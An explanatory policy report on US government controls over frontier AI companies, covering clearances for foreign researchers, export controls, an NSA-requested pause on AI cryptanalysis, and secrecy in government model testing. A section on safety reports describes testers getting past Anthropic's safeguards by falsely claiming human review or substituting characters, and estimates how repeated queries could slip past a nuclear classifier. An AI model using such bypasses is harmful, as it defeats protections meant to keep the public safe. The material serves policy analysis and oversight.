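Lutnick's withdrawal covered only these two models. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) argues that the terms of the settlement need scrutiny. Tucker's *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (2026) reported that in August many details of the process the government and the companies were developing for future models were still confidential. A foreign researcher considering a job at a frontier company can't tell from public rules whether she will be allowed to use its next model.

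### How many people would each rule affect?

The AI companies don't publish how many of their researchers are foreign citizens. The usual substitutes are two sets of figures that Just Security cites, but neither counts the foreign citizens among these companies' researchers.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, found that roughly 70% of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. That group can include US citizens. Elon Musk and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, for example, are foreign-born citizens, and an American with a doctorate from Oxford would count as foreign-educated. The figure also covers only leading researchers, who may differ from the rest of a company's technical staff.

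MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, tracked people who published at leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS 2024. It found that 38% had done their undergraduate degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier, and that 72% of China-educated AI researchers worked at US institutions. These figures use the place of a first degree as a stand-in for origin, so they count a naturalized American who went to college in Beijing as China-educated but leave out a Chinese citizen who went to college in Michigan.

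A hypothetical team of 1,000 technical staff illustrates the scale. If CSET's 70% holds for this team, 700 people are foreign-born or foreign-educated. The other assumptions are that 30% to 70% of those 700 are not US citizens, and that 30% to 60% of the non-citizens have green cards or protected status. In addition, 350 people on the team are assumed to have sensitive access, and the company's vetting is assumed to reject 1% to 5% of them.

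| Rule | People stopped | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance | 210 to 490 | Classified work, apart from rare exceptions |
| Export law | 84 to 343 | Controlled technology, unless a licence or exception applies |
| Company vetting | 4 to 18 | A particular sensitive role |

Only the 70% figure comes from research. The other percentages are guesses, so the ranges are wide. On almost any plausible assumptions, the clearance rule would exclude more people than export law, because it also excludes permanent residents. Vetting would exclude far fewer people than either, unless the company rejected a large share of applicants.

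The clearance row covers only people who can't qualify. Many more wouldn't have a clearance because their work doesn't require one. If 50 of the 1,000 were cleared, the other 950, including hundreds of Americans, would be shut out of the classified work. As long as classified work is a small part of what the company does, most of them lose little. The citizenship requirement would matter far more if the main research also required clearances.

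### Do restrictions drive researchers away?

There is no good public evidence on whether the June controls made anyone leave an AI company or turn down a job. The closest comparison is the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ran from 2018 to 2022 and was intended to counter Chinese economic espionage. It also led to charges against academics, and several of those cases collapsed.

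For *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in tenured or tenure-track jobs at US universities. They found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. They also tracked scientists' moves through the affiliations on published papers and found that a growing number were going back to China.

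Frightened people may have been more likely to answer the survey, and thinking about leaving is very different from leaving. There is also no comparable survey from before the initiative, so this one can't show how much of the fear the initiative caused.

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Robert Flynn and colleagues, 2024) uses a stronger design. It draws on career histories to compare changes in ethnically Chinese students' choices with changes in other students' choices over the same years. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to attend a US doctoral programme, and those who did attend became 4% less likely to stay afterwards. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead.

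This is decent evidence that the United States loses some researchers because of political hostility, but it can't isolate the effect of the China Initiative, because visa rules, tariffs and public attitudes were changing at the same time. It is weaker still as evidence about frontier companies, because they pay far more than universities and offer computing power that few places can match. But a foreign employee under an order like June's can lose access to the model overnight, regardless of her conduct, while a professor under suspicion can usually keep working with her own data.

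### The case for excluding people by nationality

Supporters of exclusion have mostly focused on the national laboratories. The defence authorization act for 2025 barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, starting in April 2025. The main exceptions are for people who are also US citizens or permanent residents and for individual cases where the Energy Secretary grants a waiver (Ambrose 2024, *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries*).

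In January 2026, Tom Cotton, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and ten other Republican senators asked for Chinese nationals to be barred from every national laboratory and from the laboratories' information and technology. Their aim was to protect the Genesis Mission, the government's large AI research programme. According to The Washington Times (2026), they wrote that as many as 3,200 Chinese nationals, not counting permanent residents, had been approved for access in recent years.

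That figure measures access rather than theft, but the senators had a serious precedent. According to the CIA, Chinese espionage in the 1990s obtained secrets about every deployed US nuclear warhead. The senators argued that vetting can't cope with so many people and can't reliably identify members of the Chinese Communist Party, who number about 98 million. They added that Beijing can force even scientists with no government ties to hand over what they have learned.

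The argument about compulsion is hard to dismiss because it doesn't require the scientist to be disloyal. A background check examines her past, so she could honestly pass it and still come under pressure a year later, when an official visits her parents.

Citizenship is a poor measure of who is vulnerable to foreign pressure. An American citizen whose parents live in Shanghai may be easier to pressure than a Chinese citizen whose whole family has moved to California. Spies can also avoid a nationality rule by lying. Constantin reported that Anthropic told investors that people had sought jobs there under false identities, and that state-backed actors might pressure employees after they joined. A ban on Chinese citizens would do little to stop an impostor with convincing American papers, or an American whose debts could make them easier to recruit.

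Exclusion also has different consequences at a weapons laboratory and an AI company. A laboratory that excludes a Chinese physicist loses her work, but she is unlikely to be able to design American warheads for another employer. An AI researcher whom a US company rejects can work for a competitor in China, which recruits abroad through state programmes such as Qiming. Rejecting her removes one way for knowledge to leak but may give the competitor a skilled employee. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely she was to leak something and how much her work would help the competitor, and nobody has measured either for frontier AI.

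### The case for graded vetting

Just Security's alternative is to make the checks stricter as access becomes more dangerous. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and government watch lists. People who use unreleased models, or who test them for dangerous biological or cyber abilities, would answer questions about their foreign contacts. The few who could copy the weights or switch off a model's safeguards would go through something close to the government's clearance process. The SL5 standard, a proposed set of defences against the most capable state attackers, also grades vetting this way.

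One provision in arms export rules already allows certain transfers to foreign employees if their organization has checked them for "substantive contacts" with particular countries. The organization must look for regular travel there, continuing contact with the country's agents or nationals, business ties and other conduct that suggests a risk, but nationality alone doesn't bar an employee.

The approach is hard for a private company to carry out. An AI company can search public records and interview an applicant's former colleagues, but it can't check an intelligence agency's files to see whether a former employer is a front. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that, after the OpenAI arrest, researchers called for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. Such controls would limit the damage when vetting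 fails.

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of 5 June, offers AI companies help with security work they can't do alone. It gave the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). The deadline was 3 October. The agencies can vet staff, share intelligence on threats, run joint exercises that test a company's defences by attacking them, and help to secure data centres. It is not public which companies have accepted help with vetting or what the agencies tell them about an employee.

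The order came one week after the offer and shut out foreign employees regardless of any vetting. Checking its staff as thoroughly as the government wanted would not have helped a company on 12 June.

California law complicates background checks. Most frontier companies are headquartered there, and the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer pays an outside firm to investigate an applicant. The employer has to disclose what the investigation covers, get written permission and let the applicant ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these duties can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate shouldn't see a counterintelligence assessment.

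Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation. Congress could also override the California rules for a narrow set of jobs. Either approach would protect intelligence sources, but an applicant would have little chance to correct a mistake, such as an investigator confusing two people with the same common name. The Pentagon normally gives people it refuses a clearance a statement of reasons and a chance to appeal, but a rejected job applicant might get neither.

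Companies generally can't hire only citizens, because federal law forbids employers to reject permanent residents, refugees and asylees for not being citizens unless a law, regulation or government contract requires citizenship. In April, Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, proposed an "accelerated pathway to citizenship" for foreign researchers. This would eventually make many of them eligible for clearances and exempt them from the deemed-export rules. It wouldn't reduce any risk of foreign pressure, so companies would still need to vet them.

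### The United Kingdom

British clearances depend less on citizenship than on how long a person has lived in the UK. The government's vetting agency normally expects five years of UK residence for Security Check clearance, which allows regular access to Secret material, and ten years for Developed Vetting, which allows regular access to Top Secret material. Residence matters because investigators find it much easier to check the background of someone who has lived in Britain.

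An Indian citizen who has worked in London for six years could qualify for Britain's Security Check clearance. In the United States, she would be ineligible for clearance even after 20 years as a permanent resident. The British residence rule excludes different people, including some Britons. A British researcher who has just returned from eight years in California, for example, might struggle to get Security Check clearance.

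Britain's intelligence agencies, MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, hire only British citizens, and the government reserves some other posts for citizens too. Britain has no general equivalent of the American deemed-export rule, but many foreign researchers in sensitive subjects need government approval before they can get a visa. Nationals of some allied countries are exempt from this requirement.

A British security clearance did not exempt its holder from the American controls. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had helped Anthropic look for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release. Under the letter of 12 June, Anthropic would have needed a US licence to let the institute's British staff use the model again.

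## Can the government require clearances for research itself?

The June export order restricted who could use two finished models. By the autumn, the government was asking AI companies to stop research in cryptanalysis, the search for weaknesses in the codes that protect bank payments, private messages and software updates. On 6 December 2026, Reuters reported that the NSA was considering requiring security clearances for such sensitive work in the AI industry. Companies usually need cleared staff because they have taken on classified government work, but this rule would apparently cover research that they chose and paid for themselves.

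### The 2026 cryptography pause

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the government that they were progressing faster than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work.

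Anthropic has held off on cryptography research since October, according to one of two unnamed sources in a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The sources said Google's cryptography research stopped in November. OpenAI also paused, though Reuters gave no date. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to confine any further research to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency.

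The public learned of the problem on 2 December, when the NSA told operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, codes designed to withstand quantum computers. The agency said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some codes in current use (quoted in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Eight technology companies, including Apple and Microsoft, backed the call. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed but couldn't yet share all the details. He told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curve cryptography, the two main families of older public-key codes. Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, lost more than 20% of its value, according to Wheatley (2026), *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*.

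The chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid but said it posed no immediate threat, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, reported them promptly and consulted the government on what to disclose and when. The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates. They also said they would move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

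The joint statement confirms the discoveries but does not mention a pause. The evidence for the pause comes from unnamed people who spoke to several news organizations, and from a podcast on which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the government's right to make decisions about such work. The NSA very probably did ask for a pause, but it is unclear how much work stopped. VandeHei could not establish whether every company complied. Anthropic had recently published papers on lattices, the mathematics behind much of post-quantum cryptography, so either the pause didn't cover that subject or the company had done the work before it began.

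### What is the NSA considering?

Reuters' sources described three possible rules:

- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- Commercial users of AI models would be less able to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings from AI-backed code-breaking.

OpenAI and Anthropic already do something close to the second and third. They say they reported their findings promptly and are strengthening safeguards so that their models don't help develop new attacks on widely used codes. The clearance requirement would be a much bigger change.

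Requiring clearances for research also fits badly with the existing clearance system, which ties each request to a classified contract. A researcher studying RSA on her employer's computers has no classified contract. The NSA would have to find a way to classify her research, persuade the company to do it under a government contract, or get the government to create a new kind of clearance.

The NSA has shown its proposals to AI companies, but the text isn't public. Reuters could not determine whether they would become formal requirements, how the government would impose them, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply. *The NSA looks to tighten its grip on AI companies and research* (Oreskovic, 7 December 2026) questioned whether the NSA, which the industry doesn't much trust, or a more traditional regulator would enforce them. The Commerce Department has historically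 controlled the spread of American cryptography.

A university mathematician who uses a public AI model to attack a cipher probably wouldn't need a clearance if the rule covered only the AI industry. But the limits on commercial users could still stop her, because the model might refuse to help.

### Can officials classify a company's own discovery?

Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it, or had someone produce it. If Anthropic's employees find a faster way to break RSA using the company's money and computers, the result doesn't obviously meet any of these conditions. The order defines control as the originating agency's authority to regulate access to the information, so the NSA doesn't gain control of a discovery by wanting to keep it secret.

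The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, has a more specific rule in its information security manual. When a company does research independently, without access to related classified information, officials may not classify the results unless the government first acquires a proprietary interest in them or the company asks for classification. Under this rule, the NSA could not classify such a discovery by Anthropic over the company's objection unless the government first acquired rights to it.

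The rule offers much less protection once a company works closely with the NSA. If the agency shows a cleared researcher its secret methods for attacking a code, her later results on the same problem may draw on classified information. Work that a company does for the agency under contract is also easier to classify. This presumably includes anything that the Anthropic engineers reportedly working inside the NSA produce there. The small coordinating team that the NSA reportedly wanted could have a similar effect, because a company might join voluntarily and later find that it no longer controls its team's results.

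The executive order also forbids officials to classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. This protects most mathematics, but a practical attack on RSA clearly relates to national security.

Prosecutors might instead rely on Section 798 of the federal criminal code, which punishes people who disclose classified information about government codes. It defines "classified" by whether an agency has designated the information for restricted distribution, without mentioning who owns it. The government could argue that this covers a private discovery about a code that federal agencies use. That would be an aggressive reading, and a court would have to consider whether the Constitution allows the government to criminalize publishing one's own mathematics.

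### What other legal tools does the government have?

The Atomic Energy Act is the clearest example of a law that can make private research secret from the start. Its "restricted data" category includes information about how to design nuclear weapons and produce the material in them, regardless of who discovered it. If an AI model produced a new warhead design, that design could be restricted data before any official had seen it.

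The government tested this power under the Atomic Energy Act in 1979, when it sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The writer had used interviews and public sources. A judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no appeals court ruled on whether the act was constitutional. The act does not cover cryptography, so Congress would have to pass a similar law for code-breaking, which would probably face the same constitutional challenge.

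The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order an inventor to keep an invention secret, even if the government has no stake in the invention. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies, and if an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office issues a secrecy order. An order lasts up to a year, but the office can renew it repeatedly. The inventor can seek compensation. Deliberately breaking the order is punishable by up to two years in prison.

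A secrecy order applies only to an invention in a patent application. The patent office therefore can't impose one on a company that never applies for a patent on its attack, and patent law excludes pure mathematics anyway. Past orders on cryptography also provoked strong objections. In 1978, the office imposed one on George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and lifted it within months after his university protested. The 1987 order against Israeli cryptographers was even odder, because they had done the work abroad and had already lectured on it.

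Export controls don't depend on patents or government ownership. The Commerce Department's list already covers some technology for making code-breaking products, and the department can add licence requirements by letter, as it did with Anthropic in June. The rules generally exempt published information and fundamental research whose results scientists ordinarily share. But research doesn't qualify as fundamental if the researchers accept secrecy restrictions for business or national security reasons. By withholding their methods, OpenAI and Anthropic may have made it easier for the government to restrict what they tell foreign colleagues.

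Even so, export law can't substitute for a clearance requirement, because it leaves Americans and permanent residents free to study RSA together in San Francisco.

The government can achieve more through contracts. The NSA could offer a company money, computing power or classified knowledge if it uses only cleared staff and submits papers for review. A company is free to refuse, but as Anthropic's experience with the Pentagon shows, a supplier that refuses the government's terms can lose far more than one contract.

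The NSA seems to have used an informal request so far, which has a precedent in cryptography. In 1981, after several disputes between the NSA and academics, a committee that included both recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publication, and some did. The system resembled the proposed first look, except that authors could ignore the NSA's advice.

The government can make an informal request quickly and without proving that it has legal authority, but researchers then have no published rule to read or formal order to appeal. VandeHei compares the current process to a secret regulatory regime, reporting that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays them. The Supreme Court ruled in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not use threats to make private companies suppress other people's speech.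 A researcher whose employer stopped her work under government pressure could try to use that ruling, but she would have to show coercion. That would be difficult at OpenAI, where the chief executive says the government is right.

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The last major American attempt to control cryptography concerned products that protect information. Until 1996, the government treated strong encryption software as a munition, and companies generally needed permission to sell it abroad, so they sold foreigners deliberately weakened versions. In 1993, the government also promoted the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption device designed so that officials could obtain the keys, but few people bought it.

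The controls did not stop strong encryption from spreading. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program, PGP, appeared on the internet in 1991 and soon reached other countries. Investigators spent three years considering whether Zimmermann had broken export law, then closed the case without charges. His supporters printed the program's source code as a book, because the rules allowed the export of printed books. Foreign programmers could write their own encryption software, so the controls mainly cost American companies sales. The government dropped most of the controls in 2000.

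Researchers also challenged the controls in court. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued as a graduate student at Berkeley because he wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and in 1999 an appeals panel ruled, two to one, that the licensing system was an unlawful restraint on publication. The appeals court withdrew that decision to rehear the case but never did, because the government relaxed the rules. In 2000, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, and sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the controls were valid. A judge in Washington, DC, had sided with the government in a similar case in 1996.

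These rulings would help a researcher who wanted to publish an attack on RSA, but she could still lose. Bernstein's program protected messages, whereas hers would expose them, and a court might accept that publishing a working attack would cause immediate harm. The rulings also leave largely open whether the government can forbid the research itself. Writing a proof looks like speech, but running a model on thousands of chips for a month to break a particular key looks more like conduct, which the government has more freedom to regulate. A requirement broad enough to cover both would be easier to challenge than one limited to building and running attacks.

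### Is a clearance requirement a good idea?

Altman said on a podcast that code-breaking is a "huge national security issue" and that the government has correctly decided that it gets to determine "who sees what when". There is a good argument for this. A company that publishes or loses a practical attack could expose hospitals, banks and governments that had no say, and replacing their encryption takes years. AI companies also mostly police their own security. The NSA has more experience with secret code-breaking than anyone else in the US government, and it can warn the operators of sensitive systems before the public.

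This justifies giving the government a say over dangerous findings, but it doesn't show that the NSA should decide alone or that clearances are the right method. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, said that one never knows "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". If the agency saw every discovery first, it could exploit a weakness before telling anyone how to fix it. In this case it seems to have favoured defence, since VandeHei reports that it issued its public warning sooner than even the companies expected.

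Soghoian's main objection is that the policy can't work. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters, because foreign companies would be free to do the research that Americans could not. The weaknesses have always existed, so anyone with a good enough model might find them, and foreign researchers have known since 2 December that there are weaknesses to find.

This is a strong argument against a permanent ban but a weaker one against a short delay. If important systems can move to new codes by mid-2027, keeping the details secret until then could prevent a lot of harm even if China finds the same weaknesses in 2028. The value of the delay depends on how far behind foreign researchers are. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, and that China's models were, by some estimates, only 90 days behind American ones. Those estimates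 are of models' general abilities, so China could be further behind or closer in code-breaking.

The pause also makes it harder to learn which codes are safe. As Anthropic and OpenAI said in their joint statement, cryptographers trust a code because many people have tried and failed to break it. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This seems a particularly bad time to stop testing post-quantum codes, because much of the world is about to switch to them and it would be much better to find any flaws first.

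Outside experts may be needed to establish whether a discovery is real. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post about Anthropic's earlier cryptanalysis, explains that a complete attack that runs in a few hours is easy to check, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key. Smaller improvements are harder to check. A computer can check a formal proof, but experts still have to confirm that the theorem means what the company says it does. If only people with clearances could see such results, fewer experts could catch a mistake.

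Clearances would also arrive too late for the current problem. At the average speeds the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency reported in September, an American researcher who applied on 7 December would get a Secret clearance in late June 2027 and a Top Secret clearance in early August. OpenAI and Anthropic expect to have moved their own systems to the new codes by then. Temporary eligibility could shorten the wait, but the companies would probably begin with the few cryptographers who already have clearances.

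Foreign researchers would be worse off. One of Reuters' sources said the government could classify some non-American cryptographers' work and then bar them from seeing it. A British researcher, for example, would still know what she had discovered, but she could lose her notes, her access to the model and any part in follow-up work. American companies would have to seek exemptions or restrict the research to American staff. A researcher shut out of her own work might then join a foreign rival, bringing it the knowledge the rule was meant to protect.

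A narrower rule would avoid many of these problems. The government could require companies to report serious weaknesses, restrict the details of a working attack to named people of any nationality whom it has vetted, and set an end date for the secrecy. This would protect the most dangerous information while leaving most cryptographers free to test codes.

### Would the same reasoning apply to biology or AI research?

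The argument for secrecy is stronger in biology in one way. A company can replace broken encryption with a software update, but people can't replace their immune systems, so a recipe for a dangerous virus might stay dangerous for decades. For the same reason, a short delay would help less.

Biologists have already tried a voluntary pause. In December 2011, a US government advisory board asked two journals to withhold key details of research on making the H5N1 bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals. In January 2012, flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. The board changed its mind during the pause, and the journals published the papers in full. The flu pause ended up lasting about a year, while the cryptography pause has no announced end date.

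The United States also vets some biologists without giving them security clearances. People who handle certain dangerous pathogens must pass an FBI background check. The check doesn't require citizenship, but it excludes some foreigners, such as visa holders from countries the government lists as sponsors of terrorism. Because the check controls access to physical samples, it would be harder to apply to AI-assisted biology, where the dangerous thing may be a model's answer to a question.

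This reasoning could extend much further in AI research. If an attack on RSA is too sensitive for uncleared researchers, the government could say the same of a model that can find such attacks, and then of the training methods that produced it. Those methods also make models better at ordinary mathematics and programming, so the sensitive part would be hard to separate from the rest. Altman called encryption "a little bit of special case", which suggests he wouldn't accept the same rule for OpenAI's main research. But the companies found these weaknesses while testing general-purpose models before release, and the NSA is reportedly already scrutinizing such models.

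## What can a company no longer say in public?

When Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in December that they had found weaknesses in widely used codes, they did not disclose their methods. A company may withhold information because it is classified, a contract forbids disclosure, officials have asked the company not to share it, or the company prefers not to. Outsiders often can't tell which reason applies, even though the reason determines who could make the information public.

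| Reason | Who decides | How long it lasts | Penalty for speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Government officials | Usually up to 25 years, sometimes longer | Up to ten years in prison under the main secrecy laws, and loss of clearance |
| Contract terms | The agency and the company, when they sign | As long as the contract provides | Loss of the contract, or a claim for damages |
| Government request, such as the one to pause cryptography research | The company, under whatever pressure officials apply | Until officials relent or the company stops complying | None in law, but possibly lost business |
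| Company's own choice | Management | As long as management likes | None for the company; it may fire or sue an employee who talks |

Classification leaves a company the least choice about what it can say. The executive order on classification forbids officials from classifying information to hide a violation of law or avoid embarrassment. A company that suspects officials of doing this can challenge the decision, but must keep the information secret in the meantime. Restricted Data about nuclear weapons is never declassified automatically.

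Under the government's manual for cleared contractors, a company also needs permission to publish even unclassified information about a classified contract, though it can normally announce that it has won one and describe the subject in general terms. This may partly explain why outsiders learned so little about the Pentagon's AI agreements until a lawsuit forced the release of some of them.

Companies sometimes disclose embarrassing incidents voluntarily. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic confirmed three similar incidents (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). If a model had done the same thing on a classified network, neither company could have described it without the government's permission.

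### What do the safety reports leave out?

A system card is the report a company publishes with a new model, describing the model's abilities, failings and the tests it went through. The cards from 2024 and 2025 treat nuclear tests very differently from biological and cyber tests.

Anthropic relies on the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the weapons laboratories, to test its models for nuclear risks. The May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 states of these tests: "We do not publish the results of these evaluations." It adds that the NNSA gives Anthropic only "high-level metrics and guidance". Anthropic therefore couldn't publish the full results, because it doesn't have them.

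OpenAI took another approach with o1, a reasoning model from December 2024. It tested the model's nuclear knowledge using unclassified information and published the scores. The o1 system card says that having no classified information "limits our ability to assess certain steps in the weapons development process".

Anthropic's model had the better test, because people who know how nuclear weapons work can recognize a dangerous answer that an outsider would miss. But the public learned more from OpenAI's weaker test. Readers of Anthropic's card have to trust that the NNSA would have objected to a bad result and that the company would have acted on the objection.

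Google has disclosed less about government testing. In its November 2025 announcement of Gemini 3, it said it had given the UK AI Security Institute early access but didn't report what the institute had found.

Governments have been more open about biological and cyber tests. In December 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes published a joint report on o1. The American institute gave the model 40 cybersecurity challenges. It solved 45% of them, compared with 35% for the best comparison model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, summarized the British institute's tests of whether the model behaved as intended.

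Testers have also disclosed weaknesses once a company had fixed them. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that government testers found they could get around Anthropic's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by substituting characters in it. Anthropic patched both weaknesses. OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that American testers had found a way to hijack its ChatGPT Agent, and that it had fixed the flaw within one business day. Both disclosures gave the public useful information about the safeguards without giving attackers a technique that still worked.

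### How good is the nuclear classifier?

Anthropic's work with the NNSA produced one set of published numbers. After the Top Secret evaluation in 2024, the agency wrote a list of signs that a conversation might concern nuclear weapons, in a form it could share with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that separates worrying conversations from harmless ones about topics like nuclear power or medicine.

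In August 2025, Anthropic reported that the classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary tests, catching 94.8% of the queries about nuclear weapons and raising no false alarms. Anthropic had made up the test prompts, so it could publish the results without revealing what real users asked or what the NNSA knew.

These results are good, but they establish less than they seem to. If the test included 100 harmless prompts and produced no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, a million harmless conversations would produce 30,000 false alarms, which could easily hide a handful of real ones. Anthropic reported more false alarms in real use than in the tests, notably when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news.

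If the classifier misses 5.2% of dangerous queries and each attempt is independent, someone who sends 20 has about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one past it. The other attempts would probably draw Anthropic's attention, so that person still risks being caught.

Outsiders can question this arithmetic because Anthropic published the numbers, but they can't see the NNSA's list, so they don't know whether it covers the right things. The NNSA has good reason to keep the list secret, because publishing it would show a would-be weapons maker which words to avoid.

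### What did the companies agree to with CAISI?

Most government testing of frontier models goes through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, and the two older agreements continued on new terms. Meta is not among the five companies, although SecureWorld counted them as every major American frontier company.

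The agreements are voluntary, and the full texts aren't public. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the main features:

- CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models that remained unreleased.
- Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the underlying model is able to do.
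- Experts from other agencies may take part.
- The agreements "support testing in classified environments".

The last point doesn't show that any classified tests have taken place, but if they have, the company's own researchers might not be allowed to see the prompts their model answered. They could learn that the model had failed without learning how, which would make the failure hard to fix.

Even the early agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CAISI still published results when it chose to. In June 2026, administration officials reportedly told it to pause public reports on its reviews. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to a Wall Street Journal article that cited unnamed sources and identified National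 Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI was expected to continue testing and to share its findings within the government.

The pause can't have been total or permanent. The centre has since changed its name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. But a report on a Chinese model's weaknesses supports American companies. The test of whether the centre can still publish freely would be a report on the weaknesses of an American model, which could embarrass the company and the officials who let it release the model.

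That page also makes the centre responsible for leading "unclassified evaluations", which suggests that other agencies lead the classified ones. There is some doubt about the centre's independence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Congress has not written the centre's responsibilities into law, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out, so an administration can change them, or the centre's publishing policy, at any time.

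### What does Executive Order 14409 keep secret?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026, ten days before the export controls on Anthropic's models. The order sets up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

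The other is a voluntary framework for reviewing those models. A company can ask the government whether its model is covered, and then give officials access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners". The company and the government choose these partners together. The partners might get access well before the public, though press reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence for new models.

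Access comes with "nondisclosure requirements", which the order doesn't specify. They may exist mainly to stop officials from leaking a company's unreleased model, but they could also stop the company from publishing what officials found. The threshold is classified, so a company might not be free to say that its model had crossed it. A few such announcements would let outsiders work out roughly where it is.

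The government completed the framework by its deadline of 1 August. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and submitted edits in late July, according to Fortune (2026), and Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies at a briefing on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three unnamed sources who said that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and that only participating companies would get the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

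The administration has chosen to keep the framework secret and could publish it at any time. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. Asked about the difference, a White House official said that something being unclassified doesn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

### Should the rules be public?

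The administration has given little public justification beyond that remark, but one can make a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret. If the NSA published its cyber benchmarks, companies could train models to do well or badly on them, and foreign governments could see which attacks the agency worries about and which it has overlooked. A company may also share more with officials if it knows its rivals won't read about it.

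These arguments apply to the test questions and results, but they are much weaker for the rules of the process, such as how a company enters it, who can become a trusted partner and what happens if officials find a problem. The public can know that a test is required without knowing its exact design.

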